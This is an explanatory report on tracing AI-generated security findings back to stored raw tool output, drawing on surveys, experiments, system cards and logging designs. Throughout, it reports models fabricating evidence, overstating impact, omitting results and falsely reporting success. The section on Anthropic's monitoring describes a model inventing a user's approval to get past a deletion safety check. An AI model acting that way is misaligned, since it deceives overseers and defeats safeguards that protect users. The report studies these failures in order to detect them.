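# Traceability of AI-generated security findings: linking each claim to the raw tool output that supports it

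## What makes a security finding traceable?

A security finding is a reported weakness in a named computer system, such as a web server that runs outdated software. Most findings come from scans and penetration tests. In a scan, a program sends requests to a list of machines and records what each one returns, often the name and version of the software that answered. A penetration test goes further than a scan, with authorised testers imitating an attacker to find weaknesses and assess their impact, according to *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

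Raw tool output is whatever a tool or target returned before anyone shortened, parsed or described it. A person or, increasingly, an AI model then turns that output into a finding. Most of the testers Yu and colleagues surveyed now use an AI model. A finding usually contains several claims that a reader could check separately, such as which host is affected, which version it runs and what an attacker could do. The finding is traceable if every claim in it has a citation, meaning a reference to stored evidence that software can look up.

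### The agent, the harness and the context window

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a model working in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes how the agent observes the current state, selects an action such as running a scanner, executes it, and reasons over the result before choosing the next step. The model writes a request for the action, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the tool and returns the result as more text. The ordered record of these actions and results is the trace.

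The harness also determines how much of a result the model sees. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) examined agents operating a chemistry simulator whose reports were up to 846,800 characters long. A harness can cut such a report to a fixed length and paste it into the model's input, or save it to a file that the agent searches and reads in parts. With the saved file, the agents got the correct value in their tool output about as often as with pasted text, but they gave it as their answer less often.

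The length of a run matters because every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can process at once. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a penetration-testing agent whose report contradicted evidence it had recorded three phases earlier and described files it had never opened. The early evidence had dropped out of the context window without causing a crash, and nothing left in the window distinguished forgotten material from material that never existed.

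Noumi and colleagues estimate that a context window of 200,000 tokens (word fragments) holds fewer than seven phases of a test, if standing instructions use 12,000 tokens and each phase adds 28,000. These sizes are assumed, not measured, though they are modest for scanner output. They recommend storing the evidence outside the conversation and passing along a summary of about 1,500 tokens per phase, which makes room for roughly nineteen times as many phases. This makes findings harder to trace, because the coordinating model then works from summaries and never reads the raw output. Whatever it writes is at least one step removed from what the tool returned.

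### An invented scan

Take an invented case. ExampleHTTP, a fictional web server, has a flaw in every version before 2.4.3. A tester asks an agent to run a version scan on three hosts, and the scanner returns this:

```
192.0.2.10   ExampleHTTP 2.4.1
192.0.2.11   ExampleHTTP 2.4.5
192.0.2.12   timed out
```

The model then writes, "Two of the three hosts are vulnerable and can be taken over." This sentence contains several claims, which the tool output supports to different degrees.

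| Claim | What the scan returned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Host .10 runs a vulnerable version | 2.4.1, earlier than 2.4.3 | Supported |
| Host .11 runs a vulnerable version | 2.4.5, later than 2.4.3 | Contradicted |
| Host .12 runs a vulnerable version | No answer within the time limit | Open |
| Two of the three hosts are vulnerable | One vulnerable version, one unaffected version, one unknown | Open |
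| The vulnerable hosts can be taken over | Nothing; the scan only read version numbers | Open |

The count is hard to trace because the model did not name the second host. If the second host is .11, the model compared the version numbers incorrectly, and if it is .12, the model guessed a version that the scan did not report. The count could still be right, because .12 may well run an old version, but this scan can't confirm it.

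Even the supported claim needs two pieces of evidence. The scanner output shows that the version is 2.4.1, and the vendor's list of affected versions links that version to the flaw. A claim of takeover needs a different kind of test, in which an authorised tester tries to exploit the flaw and records what happens.

Real reports contain similar errors. In Yu and colleagues' controlled penetration test, one model described a suspected password-reset flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had demonstrated a successful reset or a logged-in session. Another participant's report placed extracted credentials on host 10.11.36.5, but the evidence showed that they came from 10.11.36.99.

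The ExampleHTTP finding becomes longer and duller when it is limited to what the evidence supports: Host .10 reported version 2.4.1, which the vendor lists as affected. Host .11 reported version 2.4.5, which is unaffected. Host .12 did not answer. The scan did not test for takeover.

### Summary, pasted evidence, cited record

The simplest report is a prose summary that gives the reader only the model's conclusion. The Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!*, a blog post about the reports that open-source maintainers receive, warns that an agent's final narrative can omit uncertainty, smooth over failed attempts and present inference as fact. The ExampleHTTP sentence, for example, omits the timeout on .12. A reader who doubts the sentence has to run the scan again.

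A model can also quote lines of scanner output under its conclusion, which lets a reader compare the two. But the model generates the quotation by the same process as the conclusion, and a reader can't tell from the finished text whether the model copied a line or made it up. A model that had counted .12 as vulnerable could invent the line "192.0.2.12 ExampleHTTP 2.4.0" to support that count, and the finding would then look better supported than one without made-up evidence.

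AI-generated security reports sometimes contain invented evidence. The Chromium browser project's guidance, *Shepherding AI Reports*, lists signs of AI authorship, including proofs of concept (short programs meant to demonstrate a flaw) that call nonexistent functions, or that supposedly cause a crash but include no record of one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the company's model Claude overstating findings and occasionally fabricating data, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work.

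Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how often a model replies dishonestly when its tool fails. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, each asking for an exact value that only a tool could supply. They forced the model to call the tool and made sure the tool never returned anything usable. On the 688 questions in the main analysis, those within the tool's stated purpose, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model than those now at the frontier, replied dishonestly 14.10% of the time. Nearly all of these replies were fabrications, a category that includes passing on a garbled value as if it were real. In the few others, the model withheld the value but blamed a restriction that did not exist.

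The dishonesty rate depended most on whether the tool labeled the failure as an error. The rate was zero when the tool returned an error status, as it did for server errors and timeouts. When the tool returned "ok" with unusable content, the rate ranged from 3.5% for truncated values to 45.3% for redacted ones. Three other models showed the same problem.

This good result may not carry over to host .12, which timed out, because a scanner that covers three hosts in one run often finishes normally even when one of them doesn't respond. The harness may then pass the whole run to the model as a success with a gap in it. That is closer to the empty results in the experiment, where the dishonest rate was 8.1%. Sethi and colleagues did not test security scanners, so the comparison is only suggestive. They also found that adding one sentence, which required the model to declare the retrieval OK or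 FAILED before answering, lowered the overall rate to 0.87%. Even then, someone who receives a finding cannot tell from pasted text whether it was invented.

Traceability matters when a tool fails. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that people downstream can recover from an openly reported failure, such as "the data is unavailable", but not from a silent fabrication.

The solution is for software other than the model to store each tool call with its raw output and identifying details in an evidence record, which some papers call a receipt. The model contributes only the claim and a citation to the record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent's runtime executes the tool, signs and stores a receipt, and only then gives the model the output and the receipt's identifier. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot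 produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) puts the signing in a separate process, and its records distinguish a call that the system rejected before execution from one that ran and failed. With such a record for host .12, a reader could tell whether the scanner ran and failed or never started.

A model can still make a false claim or cite the wrong record in this arrangement, but it cannot supply its own evidence. If it claims that "host .12 is vulnerable" and the cited record shows a timeout, a reader who follows the citation can see that the record doesn't support the claim.

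### Auditable and reconstructible

A finding is auditable if an outsider can check each claim against the tool's output, and reconstructible if they can rebuild the sequence of actions that led to it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditability" more broadly, for a system's capacity to preserve enough trustworthy evidence for someone to judge whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. The narrower sense is enough for a single finding.

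Either property can exist without the other. A saved copy of the three lines from the ExampleHTTP scan makes the version claims auditable, even if nobody knows why the agent chose those hosts or whether it tried .12 a second time. If a log records every command in order but omits the results, an outsider could retrace the agent's steps but not check the version numbers. Nian and colleagues give an example with neither property, a log that records that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned.

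The Eclipse Foundation proposes that reporters hand over the prompt, along with the model version, the code examined, the tools allowed, the number of runs and any independent verification. Most of these details help a maintainer reconstruct the work, and they are particularly useful for telling a focused investigation from a request for anything that sounds alarming. But the prompt cannot replace the raw tool output, because it records what the tester asked for and not what host .10 returned.

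A complete trace is not enough to make a finding auditable in practice. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that a reviewer works backwards from a claim to its evidence, while an event log runs forwards and does not mark which events matter. Yu and colleagues had this problem when they judged the reports from their experiment. Their 20 AI-assisted testers left 2,250 files of session records and other artifacts. The evidence for a single finding was often scattered across several files, and reviewers had to piece it together before they could assess the claim. Yu and colleagues concluded that auditing requires explicit links from each claim to its evidence.

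The link between a claim and its supporting record can be wrong even when the record is sound. In the system that Kim and colleagues built, ordinary software extracts the records from the session transcript, but a model decides which records belong together and which claim they support. The system keeps these two layers separate so that a reviewer can see what the software captured and what the model inferred.

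### Truth and support

Output supports a claim if, taken as genuine, it bears out the claim. Whether the claim is true depends on the system itself. To see the difference, suppose that an administrator has updated host .10 to version 2.4.4 but the server still displays its old version number, and that the silent host .12 runs 2.4.0. The ExampleHTTP scan could not have revealed either fact. These suppositions apply only to the following table.

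| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the output** | "Host .10 reported version 2.4.1." | "Host .10 runs a version with the flaw." |
| **Not supported by the output** | "Host .12 runs a version with the flaw." | "Host .11 runs a version with the flaw." |

The claim about .12 is a lucky guess. A test that scores only final answers would mark it correct, and Nie and colleagues warn that an agent can reach the right answer through hallucinated reasoning. Of the papers they reviewed, 51% measured success or completion and only 11% measured how often the agent hallucinated. Unlike the benchmark, the person who receives the finding has no answer key, so they can't distinguish the lucky guess from the wrong claim about .11 without going back to the hosts.

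The false claim about .10 is a different problem. The agent worked correctly and the record is genuine, so better recording would not have caught the error. Someone has to inspect the installed software. Careful wording helps, since "reported 2.4.1" is still true even though "runs 2.4.1" is false. Basu labels claims in the report by source, so a value taken directly from tool output has a different label from an inference. Claims of absence also get a label, and the check for them is that the tool returned an empty result. That check needs care, because "the scan found no vulnerable version on .12" is literally true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the host is safe.

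## How do reports written by models depart from the tool output?

A report can depart from the tool output in at least seven ways. The examples in this table use the invented ExampleHTTP scan, in which only host .10 returned a vulnerable version.

| Error | Example in a report | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | "A second scan of .12 found version 2.4.0." | One scan only |
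| Wrong count or value | "Host .10 runs version 2.1.4." | Version 2.4.1 |
| Wrong host | "Host .11 runs version 2.4.1." | Version 2.4.1 on host .10 |
| Inference stated as an observation | "Testing confirmed the flaw on .10." | A version number, and no test of the flaw |
| False "nothing found" | "Host .12 has no vulnerable software." | A timeout |
| Overstated impact | "An attacker can read every file on .10." | No attempt to read a file |
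| Omitted result | A list of findings without host .10 | Version 2.4.1 on host .10 |

A reader who has the scanner output can catch a wrong value or a wrong host by comparing two lines. An inference stated as an observation is harder to catch, because host .10 may well have the flaw and the wording hides the fact that nobody tested for it. Omissions are the hardest to catch, because a reader could follow every citation in a report that leaves out host .10 and find nothing wrong.

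One sentence can also contain several errors. "A second scan confirmed that attackers can take over .12" combines an invented tool call with an overstated impact.

### What testers say about their models

The most detailed evidence on such errors in security work comes from a survey and a controlled experiment that Yu and colleagues published in November 2026. They surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 103 of them in security jobs. All but eight had used a tool based on a language model in the previous year, and just over half of these users relied mainly on a general coding agent.

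The respondents used models more than they trusted them. When confirming vulnerabilities and their impact, 79.5% used a model in more than a quarter of cases, but only 36.8% thought a model could do this work alone or with limited checking. Three quarters of users said they substantially verified a model's output before building on it.

Users could also name up to two problems they met most often. Misunderstanding of the environment or the direction of attack, a category that includes misread tool output, came up in 37.1% of answers, and incorrect technical judgments in 27.0%. Incorrect judgments were named by 20 of the 60 people who usually gave the model a whole goal and by 3 of the 18 who used it for small pieces of work. The second group is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

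Even if a model could do all the technical work, 85% of respondents would keep a human involved, and more than half of those said one reason was to check the results. All of these answers are impressions from volunteers, and about 96% came from internet addresses in mainland China. They are a better guide to what testers worry about than to how often models make mistakes.

### Forty testers on the same network

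For the experiment, Yu and colleagues recruited 40 testers and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical copy of one network, knowing only its entry address and which parts they had permission to test.

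Reviewers then split each tester's reports into candidate findings and merged those with the same target address, point of attack and result. They accepted a candidate only if the recorded evidence demonstrated it and it added something the other findings did not. For example, exporting more data from a database the tester could already access did not count as a second finding.

The testers with a model averaged 15.3 accepted findings, against 5.6 for the testers without one, and they had more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. They also averaged more findings of high or critical severity, 9.4 against 4.1. Thirteen testers with a model had findings on the internal networks behind the exposed servers, compared with three testers without one.

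A tester working without a model nevertheless got the highest individual score. Using a model also led more testers to go outside the permitted scope. Of the 20 who had one, 15 did so at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. When Yu and colleagues ran the same agent alone, it produced 22 accepted findings, none of them on the internal networks.

### More candidates, and perhaps more errors

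The model group's reports contained 411 candidate findings, and the human-only group's contained 139. Yu and colleagues give a rejection rate of 25.5% for the model group but don't report one for the human-only group. The 20 human-only testers averaged 5.6 accepted findings each, or 112 in total, which leaves 27 rejected, a rate of about 19%.

| | With a model | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 411 | 139 |
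| Accepted | 306 | 112 |
| Rejected | 105 | 27 |
| Rejection rate | 25.5% | 19.4% |
| Candidates per accepted finding | 1.34 | 1.24 |

The average of 5.6 is rounded, so the total could be 111, 112 or 113. Yu and colleagues also state that the model group produced 173% more accepted findings, and only a total of 112 gives that percentage.

The model group gave reviewers 272 more candidates to check than the human-only group did, and reviewers accepted most of the extra ones. At the human-only group's rejection rate, the model group's 306 accepted findings would have required about 380 candidates, so its higher rejection rate accounts for only about 31 of the additional 272.

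The higher rate matters more if we count only the wasted checks. Rejections rose by 78, from 27 to 105. The increase in volume alone would have added about 53, and the higher rate added the other 25.

The model group's true error rate may not have been higher. A standard test that treats all 550 candidates as independent gives a p-value of 0.14, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven if the two true rates were equal. Even this overstates the evidence, because candidates from the same tester probably share that tester's habits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models multiply the number of candidates reviewers must check, but weak evidence that each candidate is less reliable. Open-source maintainers also complain about the added reviewing.

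The 25.5% includes candidates that reviewers rejected for lack of support and others they rejected because they were not separate findings, so it is not a rate of false statements. A report can also describe a real flaw but give the wrong address for it. People submit unsupported or duplicate findings too, and the figure for the human-only group was 19.4%.

### Errors in the testers' reports

The report that placed stolen credentials on the wrong host described a real discovery, but an owner who acted on it would investigate that host and leave the exposed one alone. The account takeover claim had the right target, JumpServer, a gateway that administrators use to reach other machines, but it overstated the impact. That error could push a suspected flaw to the top of a repair list.

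Two testers discovered that results were missing from their reports. One reminded the model to look for earlier discoveries, and it found several omitted ones in its execution records. The other asked the model to check that the report was complete, and it found omitted results in its own notes. Both testers had a reason to ask because they had watched the work for hours. Someone who received only the finished report would not have known that anything was missing.

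A premature "nothing found" can end a test. One model reported that it had exhausted the attack paths it had tried. When the tester asked it to explore more broadly, it gained another foothold and reached the internal networks. Another tester accepted a similar assessment, that no viable opportunities remained, and stopped testing. It is unclear from this account whether that assessment was right. But all the testers were given the same network, and 13 of the 20 who used a model found something on its internal part, so a model's failure to find a route is weak evidence that no route exists.

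People or models found some errors when they repeated the work. One tester ran a proof of concept that the model had written, and it failed. The model then corrected the program and the technical details in the report. Another tester asked the model to review its own report. The model found inconsistencies, ran the test again and changed the description. One model also noticed that its tester had misread network routing information.

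Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 occasions on which a tester intervened in the model's work. The tester pointed out an error or inconsistency in only 40 of them. The models may have made more errors than this, since testers can correct only the errors they notice.

### Why 2,250 files did not settle the matter

The 2,250 files average about 112 for each tester who had a model, and the model traces alone held 106,593 log records, more than 5,000 per tester. Without links from claims to records, reviewers had to search for the few relevant ones.

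A reviewer checking the credentials reported on the wrong host will search the logs for 10.11.36.5, the address in the report, and find records about the wrong machine. To correct the error, the reviewer has to find when the credentials appeared and then work out which machine the agent was on, which may depend on a connection it opened in an earlier session. Omitted results are harder to trace because the report contains nothing for the reviewer to search for.

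Checking a takeover claim requires even more reading. One record of a successful login could confirm it, but to show that no login succeeded, a reviewer must check every record that could contain one.

The experiment's numbers may not apply elsewhere, because it covered one network, one eight-hour task and one combination of agent and model, with 20 people in each group. A stronger model might make fewer reporting errors, but reports could be worse without the structured templates and explicit definitions of a finding that the testers had.

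### Invented and overstated results at Anthropic

Most evidence from developers' own records comes from Anthropic. Its November 2025 report describes real intrusions in an AI-run espionage campaign. Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing, so it made these errors under instructions much like those of an ordinary penetration test. The attackers had to validate everything Claude claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

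Anthropic gives no counts and doesn't specify the kind of error. If credentials don't work, the model may have invented them, or a tool may have returned real ones after someone had changed the password. Telling which happened would require the raw output.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, gives rates for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. An automated classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that both models had trained on. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the real rates are probably higher.

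In a separate audit, a second model put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scored its behavior. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented inputs such as files and tool output less often than earlier models, and made fewer false claims to have completed a task. But it scored about the same as other recent models on leaving out important facts. Anthropic warns that the audit has limited coverage of very long sessions, where the penetration testers found omitted results.

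Anthropic found rare fabrications while monitoring its internal traffic. In one session, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 satisfied it by inventing a quotation from the user that began "Bypass limit for deletes please". A model could likewise invent the tool output it pastes into a security report, and a human reader could accept it just as the safety check accepted the quotation.

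In another session, Fable 5.1 had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had written "well done Claude!", and it reset the count to zero. In a few other sessions, it replaced an internal web address with a similar one under the wrong top-level domain, much as a security report might name the wrong host. Anthropic saw this kind of erratic behavior in fewer than 0.001% of the completions it monitored.

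*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that older Claude models frequently invented both a tool call and its result, as if a shell or database had run. Mythos Preview instead stated that it lacked the tool. In a test designed to elicit inventions by requesting a missing capability, it avoided inventing anything 84.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model.

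How often a model misreports its work can vary widely with the task and with what counts as an error. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post about an Anthropic system card from June, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of code work at 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Anthropic's classifier flagged only 0.46% of Sonnet 4.6's training episodes for a false final report. Neither of Sonnet 4.6's rates predicts how it would write up a penetration test.

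### What could cause the errors

The most obvious explanation for omitted results is that early output has dropped out of the context window. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed attempts by five penetration-testing agents and attributed 18% of the failures to forgotten context, for example when an agent found credentials early on but no longer had them when it needed to log in. However, they were explaining why attacks failed rather than why reports were inaccurate.

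In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the omitted results were still in the agents' records and notes, and the models found them once a tester asked. The models had written their reports without going back to those records and notes. A larger context window might have helped, but so might an instruction to reread them.

Sethi and colleagues tested truncated output more directly and found that cut-off values led to far fewer dishonest replies than redacted ones did. They asked only for single values, which often look damaged when cut off, so their experiment did not cover lists, which may still look complete. If a harness passes on only the first 200 hosts of a 300-host scan, a model could accurately summarize what it received and still give a wrong count. It could also report that no other host runs ExampleHTTP.

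Training could push a model to report success if claiming a result earns more reward than admitting a failure. Anthropic observed a different behavior spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. Some training tasks accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing credentials, and it then guessed credentials in other tasks too.

Instructions can also create pressure. Mythos 5.1 lied more readily than recent Claude models when prompted to, if the harm seemed low. Neither result shows that pressure produces false security findings. To show that, researchers would have to give a model the same tool output repeatedly, vary only the reward or the instructions, and count the false claims.

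A simpler explanation is that models skip checks. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, describes the model presenting guesses as facts and skipping verification steps that would have taken almost no effort. This fits the case of the tester whose model found and corrected inconsistencies in its own report as soon as the tester asked for a review. Skipped checks do not explain every case, because Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5.1's internal workings also found "knowing fabrication", which a model could commit even with the correct answer in view.

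In Yu and colleagues' experiment, two testers happened to find the same suspected JumpServer flaw using the same model. One tester's report claimed an account takeover. The other tester told the model to state that nobody had completed the exploit, and the report included that statement. Two reports are too few to establish what caused the difference, and the instruction worked only because that tester already knew what the evidence showed.

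## What must be recorded while the tools run, and by what?

An instruction to report accurately is hard to enforce unless someone can compare the report with the raw tool output. The harness should record that output, because it starts the tools, receives their results and saves files the same way each time. A model would have to reproduce the output as text after reading it, and could shorten it, change it or fail to save it.

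While building Inspectra, their penetration-testing platform, Noumi and colleagues found that a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts for part of the work) would occasionally finish successfully without writing its output file. If nothing checked for the file, the next stage skipped a whole class of vulnerabilities, and the gap looked like a clean result. They added a small piece of ordinary code that detects the missing file and writes an empty but valid record with a note about the problem.

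### One tool call, step by step

After a model requests the ExampleHTTP version scan, information can change or disappear when the harness starts the program, collects and stores its output, or passes some or all of that output back to the model.

A command may change before the program starts. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from request to program into five hops, including a wrapper that the harness adds and the shell that interprets the command. The Windows shell cmd.exe, for example, ends a command at its first line break. If the model put three scan commands on three lines, cmd.exe would run only the first, against host .10. The trace would still show a request for three hosts next to a result for one, and a reader might assume that the scanner had found nothing on the other two.

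Yang and colleagues examined 47,828 shell calls that six developers' agents made on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error 80.7% of the time. Bash calls without such content all arrived intact, so a short version scan would probably be safe. But security tests often depend on exact quotation marks and backslashes, so an altered test could fail and make a vulnerable system look secure.

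An ordinary trace records the model's request and the tool's result, so it can't show whether the request was changed on its way to the tool. When judged from traces alone, 95.1% of the production failures were attributed to the model, although the path between the model and the tool had caused more than half. To find the changes, Yang and colleagues replaced the tool with a program that reported the text it received and executed nothing. For a live scan, the harness would have to log both the arguments the model wrote and those the program received.

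When the program finishes, it returns an exit status, a number that is zero by convention on success. It also prints text on two channels, standard output for results and error output for warnings and failures. The harness should store both channels in full before it shortens anything for the model. If it cuts the output of a 300-host scan to 200 hosts and stores only that version, the record will match the model's wrong count.

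The text the model receives may also differ from what the tool returned. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, describes a setting that replaces a tool's output before Claude receives it. A developer could use this to remove passwords. An auditor then needs both versions to tell whether the model misread a line or never received it.

### What each item is for

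A complete record of the ExampleHTTP scan would answer questions like these.

| Item | What an auditor can ask |
|---|---|
| Exact command, as requested and as received | Did the scanner get all three addresses? |
| Tool version and settings | How long did the scanner wait for each host? |
| Target | Did "2.4.1" come from host .10 or another machine? |
| Start and end times | Did the scan run before or after an administrator updated .10? |
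| Exit status | Did the scanner report success or failure? |
| Standard output and error output | What did each host return, and what went wrong on .12? |
| HTTP request and response pairs | Did the server send the version number, or did the scanner infer it? |
| Screenshots | Did the browser show the application or a login page? |
| Agent and parent agent | Which agent ran the scan, and which one assigned it? |
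| Text delivered to the model | Did the model receive the line about .12? |

The target needs its own entry because the same address in a command can lead to different machines, depending on which connection the agent is using. Tool version and settings matter because a change in the scanner alone may change the result of a later scan. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, asks for both in its *Implementation Guide* for autonomous penetration testing, along with the execution parameters. The guide also lists losing tool output mid-assessment as a common pitfall.

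HTTP request-response pairs can reveal a failure that the exit status doesn't show. Noumi and colleagues describe how one wrong login setting in ZAP, a web scanner, produces logged-out traffic that looks normal. The scan runs successfully, but its results omit every page behind the login. An auditor who opened the stored responses could find a login page where the application should be.

In the procedure that Noumi and colleagues propose, the harness logs each request before deciding whether to allow it, then logs the running time and a digest of the result when the call ends. Because the request is logged first, a crash leaves a request without a result, which an auditor can see. But a refused call leaves the same record, because the published procedure doesn't log refusals. A harness should log them too, so that an auditor can tell the two apart.

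### ChainGraph: a hook, hashed files and a graph

ChainGraph, a design from October 2026, adds automatic record-keeping to Claude Code without changing the agent. It uses a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a set point, here after each tool call (dos Santos, *Thinking in Graphs*, 2026).

Claude Code passes the hook the tool's name, input and response. A short script creates a new folder and saves the command in one file and the standard output in another. It saves a SHA-256 hash of the output in a third file. The script prints nothing, so it doesn't affect the model.

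A separate graph database stores findings, hosts, credentials and attack steps, with labeled links between them. For each piece of evidence, it stores the tool's name, the hash, the file path and what captured the output, but not the output itself. Each finding links to its evidence, so a query can list the evidence behind every confirmed finding in an attack path. Dos Santos keeps the output out of the graph because long texts slow the database down and because a query could alter evidence stored there. The tester can delete a corrupted graph and rebuild it from the files.

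Dos Santos argues that a finding's provenance "cannot be hallucinated" because the harness, not the model, produces the record. This is true of the output the hook saves, as long as the model can't edit the files afterwards. But provenance also includes the link from the finding to the record, and in ChainGraph the model writes that link.

In dos Santos's example, the hook saves a tool's output as EV-004, and the agent then creates a finding and links it to EV-004. If the agent linked it to EV-003 by mistake, the query would return a genuine record with a correct hash, but for the wrong finding. Nothing in the design checks whether the linked output supports the finding. The agent may also write the evidence entry itself, so it could enter a hash and a path that match no file. A person or program would have to look for the file to discover the error.

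The sample script has other weaknesses. It saves only standard output, so if the scanner printed "192.0.2.12 timed out" to standard error, the stored file would list .10 and .11 but not mention .12. It doesn't save the exit status or the start time. If a tool returned its result some way other than standard output, as a browser tool might, the script would save an empty file and give it a valid hash.

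The hash is also stored in the same folder as the output, so anyone who edits the output can replace the hash with a new one. ChainGraph's agent has ordinary access to these files. A copy of the original hash in the graph would expose the edit, but only if someone compared the two hashes. The hash doesn't cover the saved command, so someone could change the command from a scan of .11 to a scan of .12 and the hash would still match. Preventing later changes requires storage that the agent can't write to.

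Dos Santos wrote the case study's graph of ten findings by hand, and the data contain no actual tool output. The study shows that queries can follow links that are already correct, but it does not test how well an agent would use the system. Dos Santos acknowledges that the main open problem is how reliably a model would create those links from real output.

### Calls that leave no record

ChainGraph's hook runs only after a tool call succeeds, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. Failed calls trigger a different hook, which ChainGraph doesn't use. If the agent scanned host .12 with its own command and Claude Code treated the timeout as a failure, ChainGraph would record nothing about .12.

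Hook settings can leave further gaps in the record. A hook for the Bash tool doesn't cover commands that the agent runs through PowerShell, and a hook in a user's personal settings doesn't run in Claude Code's cloud sessions. Because hooks may miss some calls, Kim and colleagues rely on the session transcript to reconstruct the full session. An organization can reduce the risk by installing hooks that users can't disable in their own settings. Claude Code hooks can also send their data to a web address, which could put the record on a server the agent can't access.

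Even a hook that covers every tool call may record too little. If an agent writes a script that sends 500 web requests, the hook receives only the command that runs the script and the output the script prints. To keep the individual requests and responses, the tester needs a recording proxy, a program that relays traffic between the script and the target and saves it.

Sub-agents are easier to cover. Claude Code runs the same hooks for them and includes each sub-agent's identifier and type in the hook data. ChainGraph's sample script discards both, so if two sub-agents scanned host .10 with the same command, an auditor couldn't tell from the files which one produced which result.

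A background job can outlast the call that started it, so a hook that runs when the call returns may save only a message that the job has started. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested background jobs with a program that logged its own start and stop times. When a Claude Code sub-agent ran the program in the background, the harness ended it 2 to 6 seconds into a 150-second run, with no notice. In a test of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness killed the program 10 to 14 seconds into a 100-second run, and the agent said the program was "still running".

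A scan that ended this way could leave a few valid results and no error. The harness should therefore write a second record when a background job ends, including the reason. If that record is missing, an auditor should treat the output as incomplete.

### Tools that wait for an answer

Some programs prompt for input before they act, and an agent's harness often cannot provide it. In the *RECEIPT* study, seven of the eight harnesses closed the program's input when no terminal was attached. The program then received no answer and either failed or continued with a default.

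Yang and colleagues ran 156 commands that normally prompt the user, with the input closed. Eighteen (11.5%) returned exit status 0 without performing the requested action. Another 81 failed with an error, and 12 went ahead without the usual confirmation. A scanner could similarly prompt the user about whether to keep trying host .12, treat the closed input as a no, and exit with status 0. An exit status of 0 alone is therefore weak evidence that a scan covered its targets.

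These commands were chosen because they prompt for input, so the 11.5% is weak evidence about commands in general. In 89,047 public agent runs, Yang and colleagues found 1,345 calls that waited for input. They did not measure how often security scanners wait for input.

Keeping the input open avoids the silent default, but the program may wait until it reaches a time limit. Yang and colleagues built a tool, also called RECEIPT, that checks with the operating system whether a program is waiting for input and, if so, gives the agent the program's name and last line of output. It detected 85.0% of 120 such waits, with no false alarms on 119 other commands. In 225 runs with five older open-weight models, false claims of success fell from 34 with closed input to 9 with the tool.

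### When a timeout becomes a negative result

Harnesses also differ in how long they let a command run. Suppose a scan of a slow host takes 60 seconds. With the default settings that Yang and colleagues list, Claude Code would wait for the result, Codex would return to the model after 10 seconds, and mini-SWE-agent, a research harness, would kill the scan after 30 seconds. The same scan could therefore produce a version number, a partial result or nothing, depending on the harness.

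The harness, or the software that processes its results, must then determine what to record for a host that didn't answer. If it records "no vulnerable version found", it turns a timeout into a negative result. Noumi and colleagues found this mistake in PyRIT, a tool that tests AI models by attacking them. When its scorer couldn't evaluate a response, PyRIT could record the attack as unsuccessful.

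They work out the effect on a test's accuracy. Let η be the share of real weaknesses that the test detects when it gets an answer, and φ the share of sound systems that it wrongly flags. Let u₁ be the share of weak systems that give no usable answer, and u₀ the same share for sound systems. Recording every missing answer as a negative lowers the detection rate to η(1 − u₁) and the false-alarm rate to φ(1 − u₀). The ratio of the two, which determines how much weight a positive result deserves, changes from η/φ to

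(η/φ) × (1 − u₁)/(1 − u₀).

Suppose a network scan detects 90% of the vulnerable hosts that answer (η), but 30% of vulnerable hosts (u₁) and 10% of the others (u₀) time out. The detection rate across all vulnerable hosts falls to 63%, and a positive result loses 22% of its weight as evidence. If both kinds of host timed out equally often, a positive result would lose no weight, but the scan would still miss the vulnerable hosts that did not answer.

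Noumi and colleagues expect u₁ to exceed u₀ in attacks on AI models, because providers are more likely to block or cut off a response when the attack is working. They give no evidence that vulnerable servers time out more often than others, but recording timeouts separately takes little effort and makes it possible to check whether this happens.

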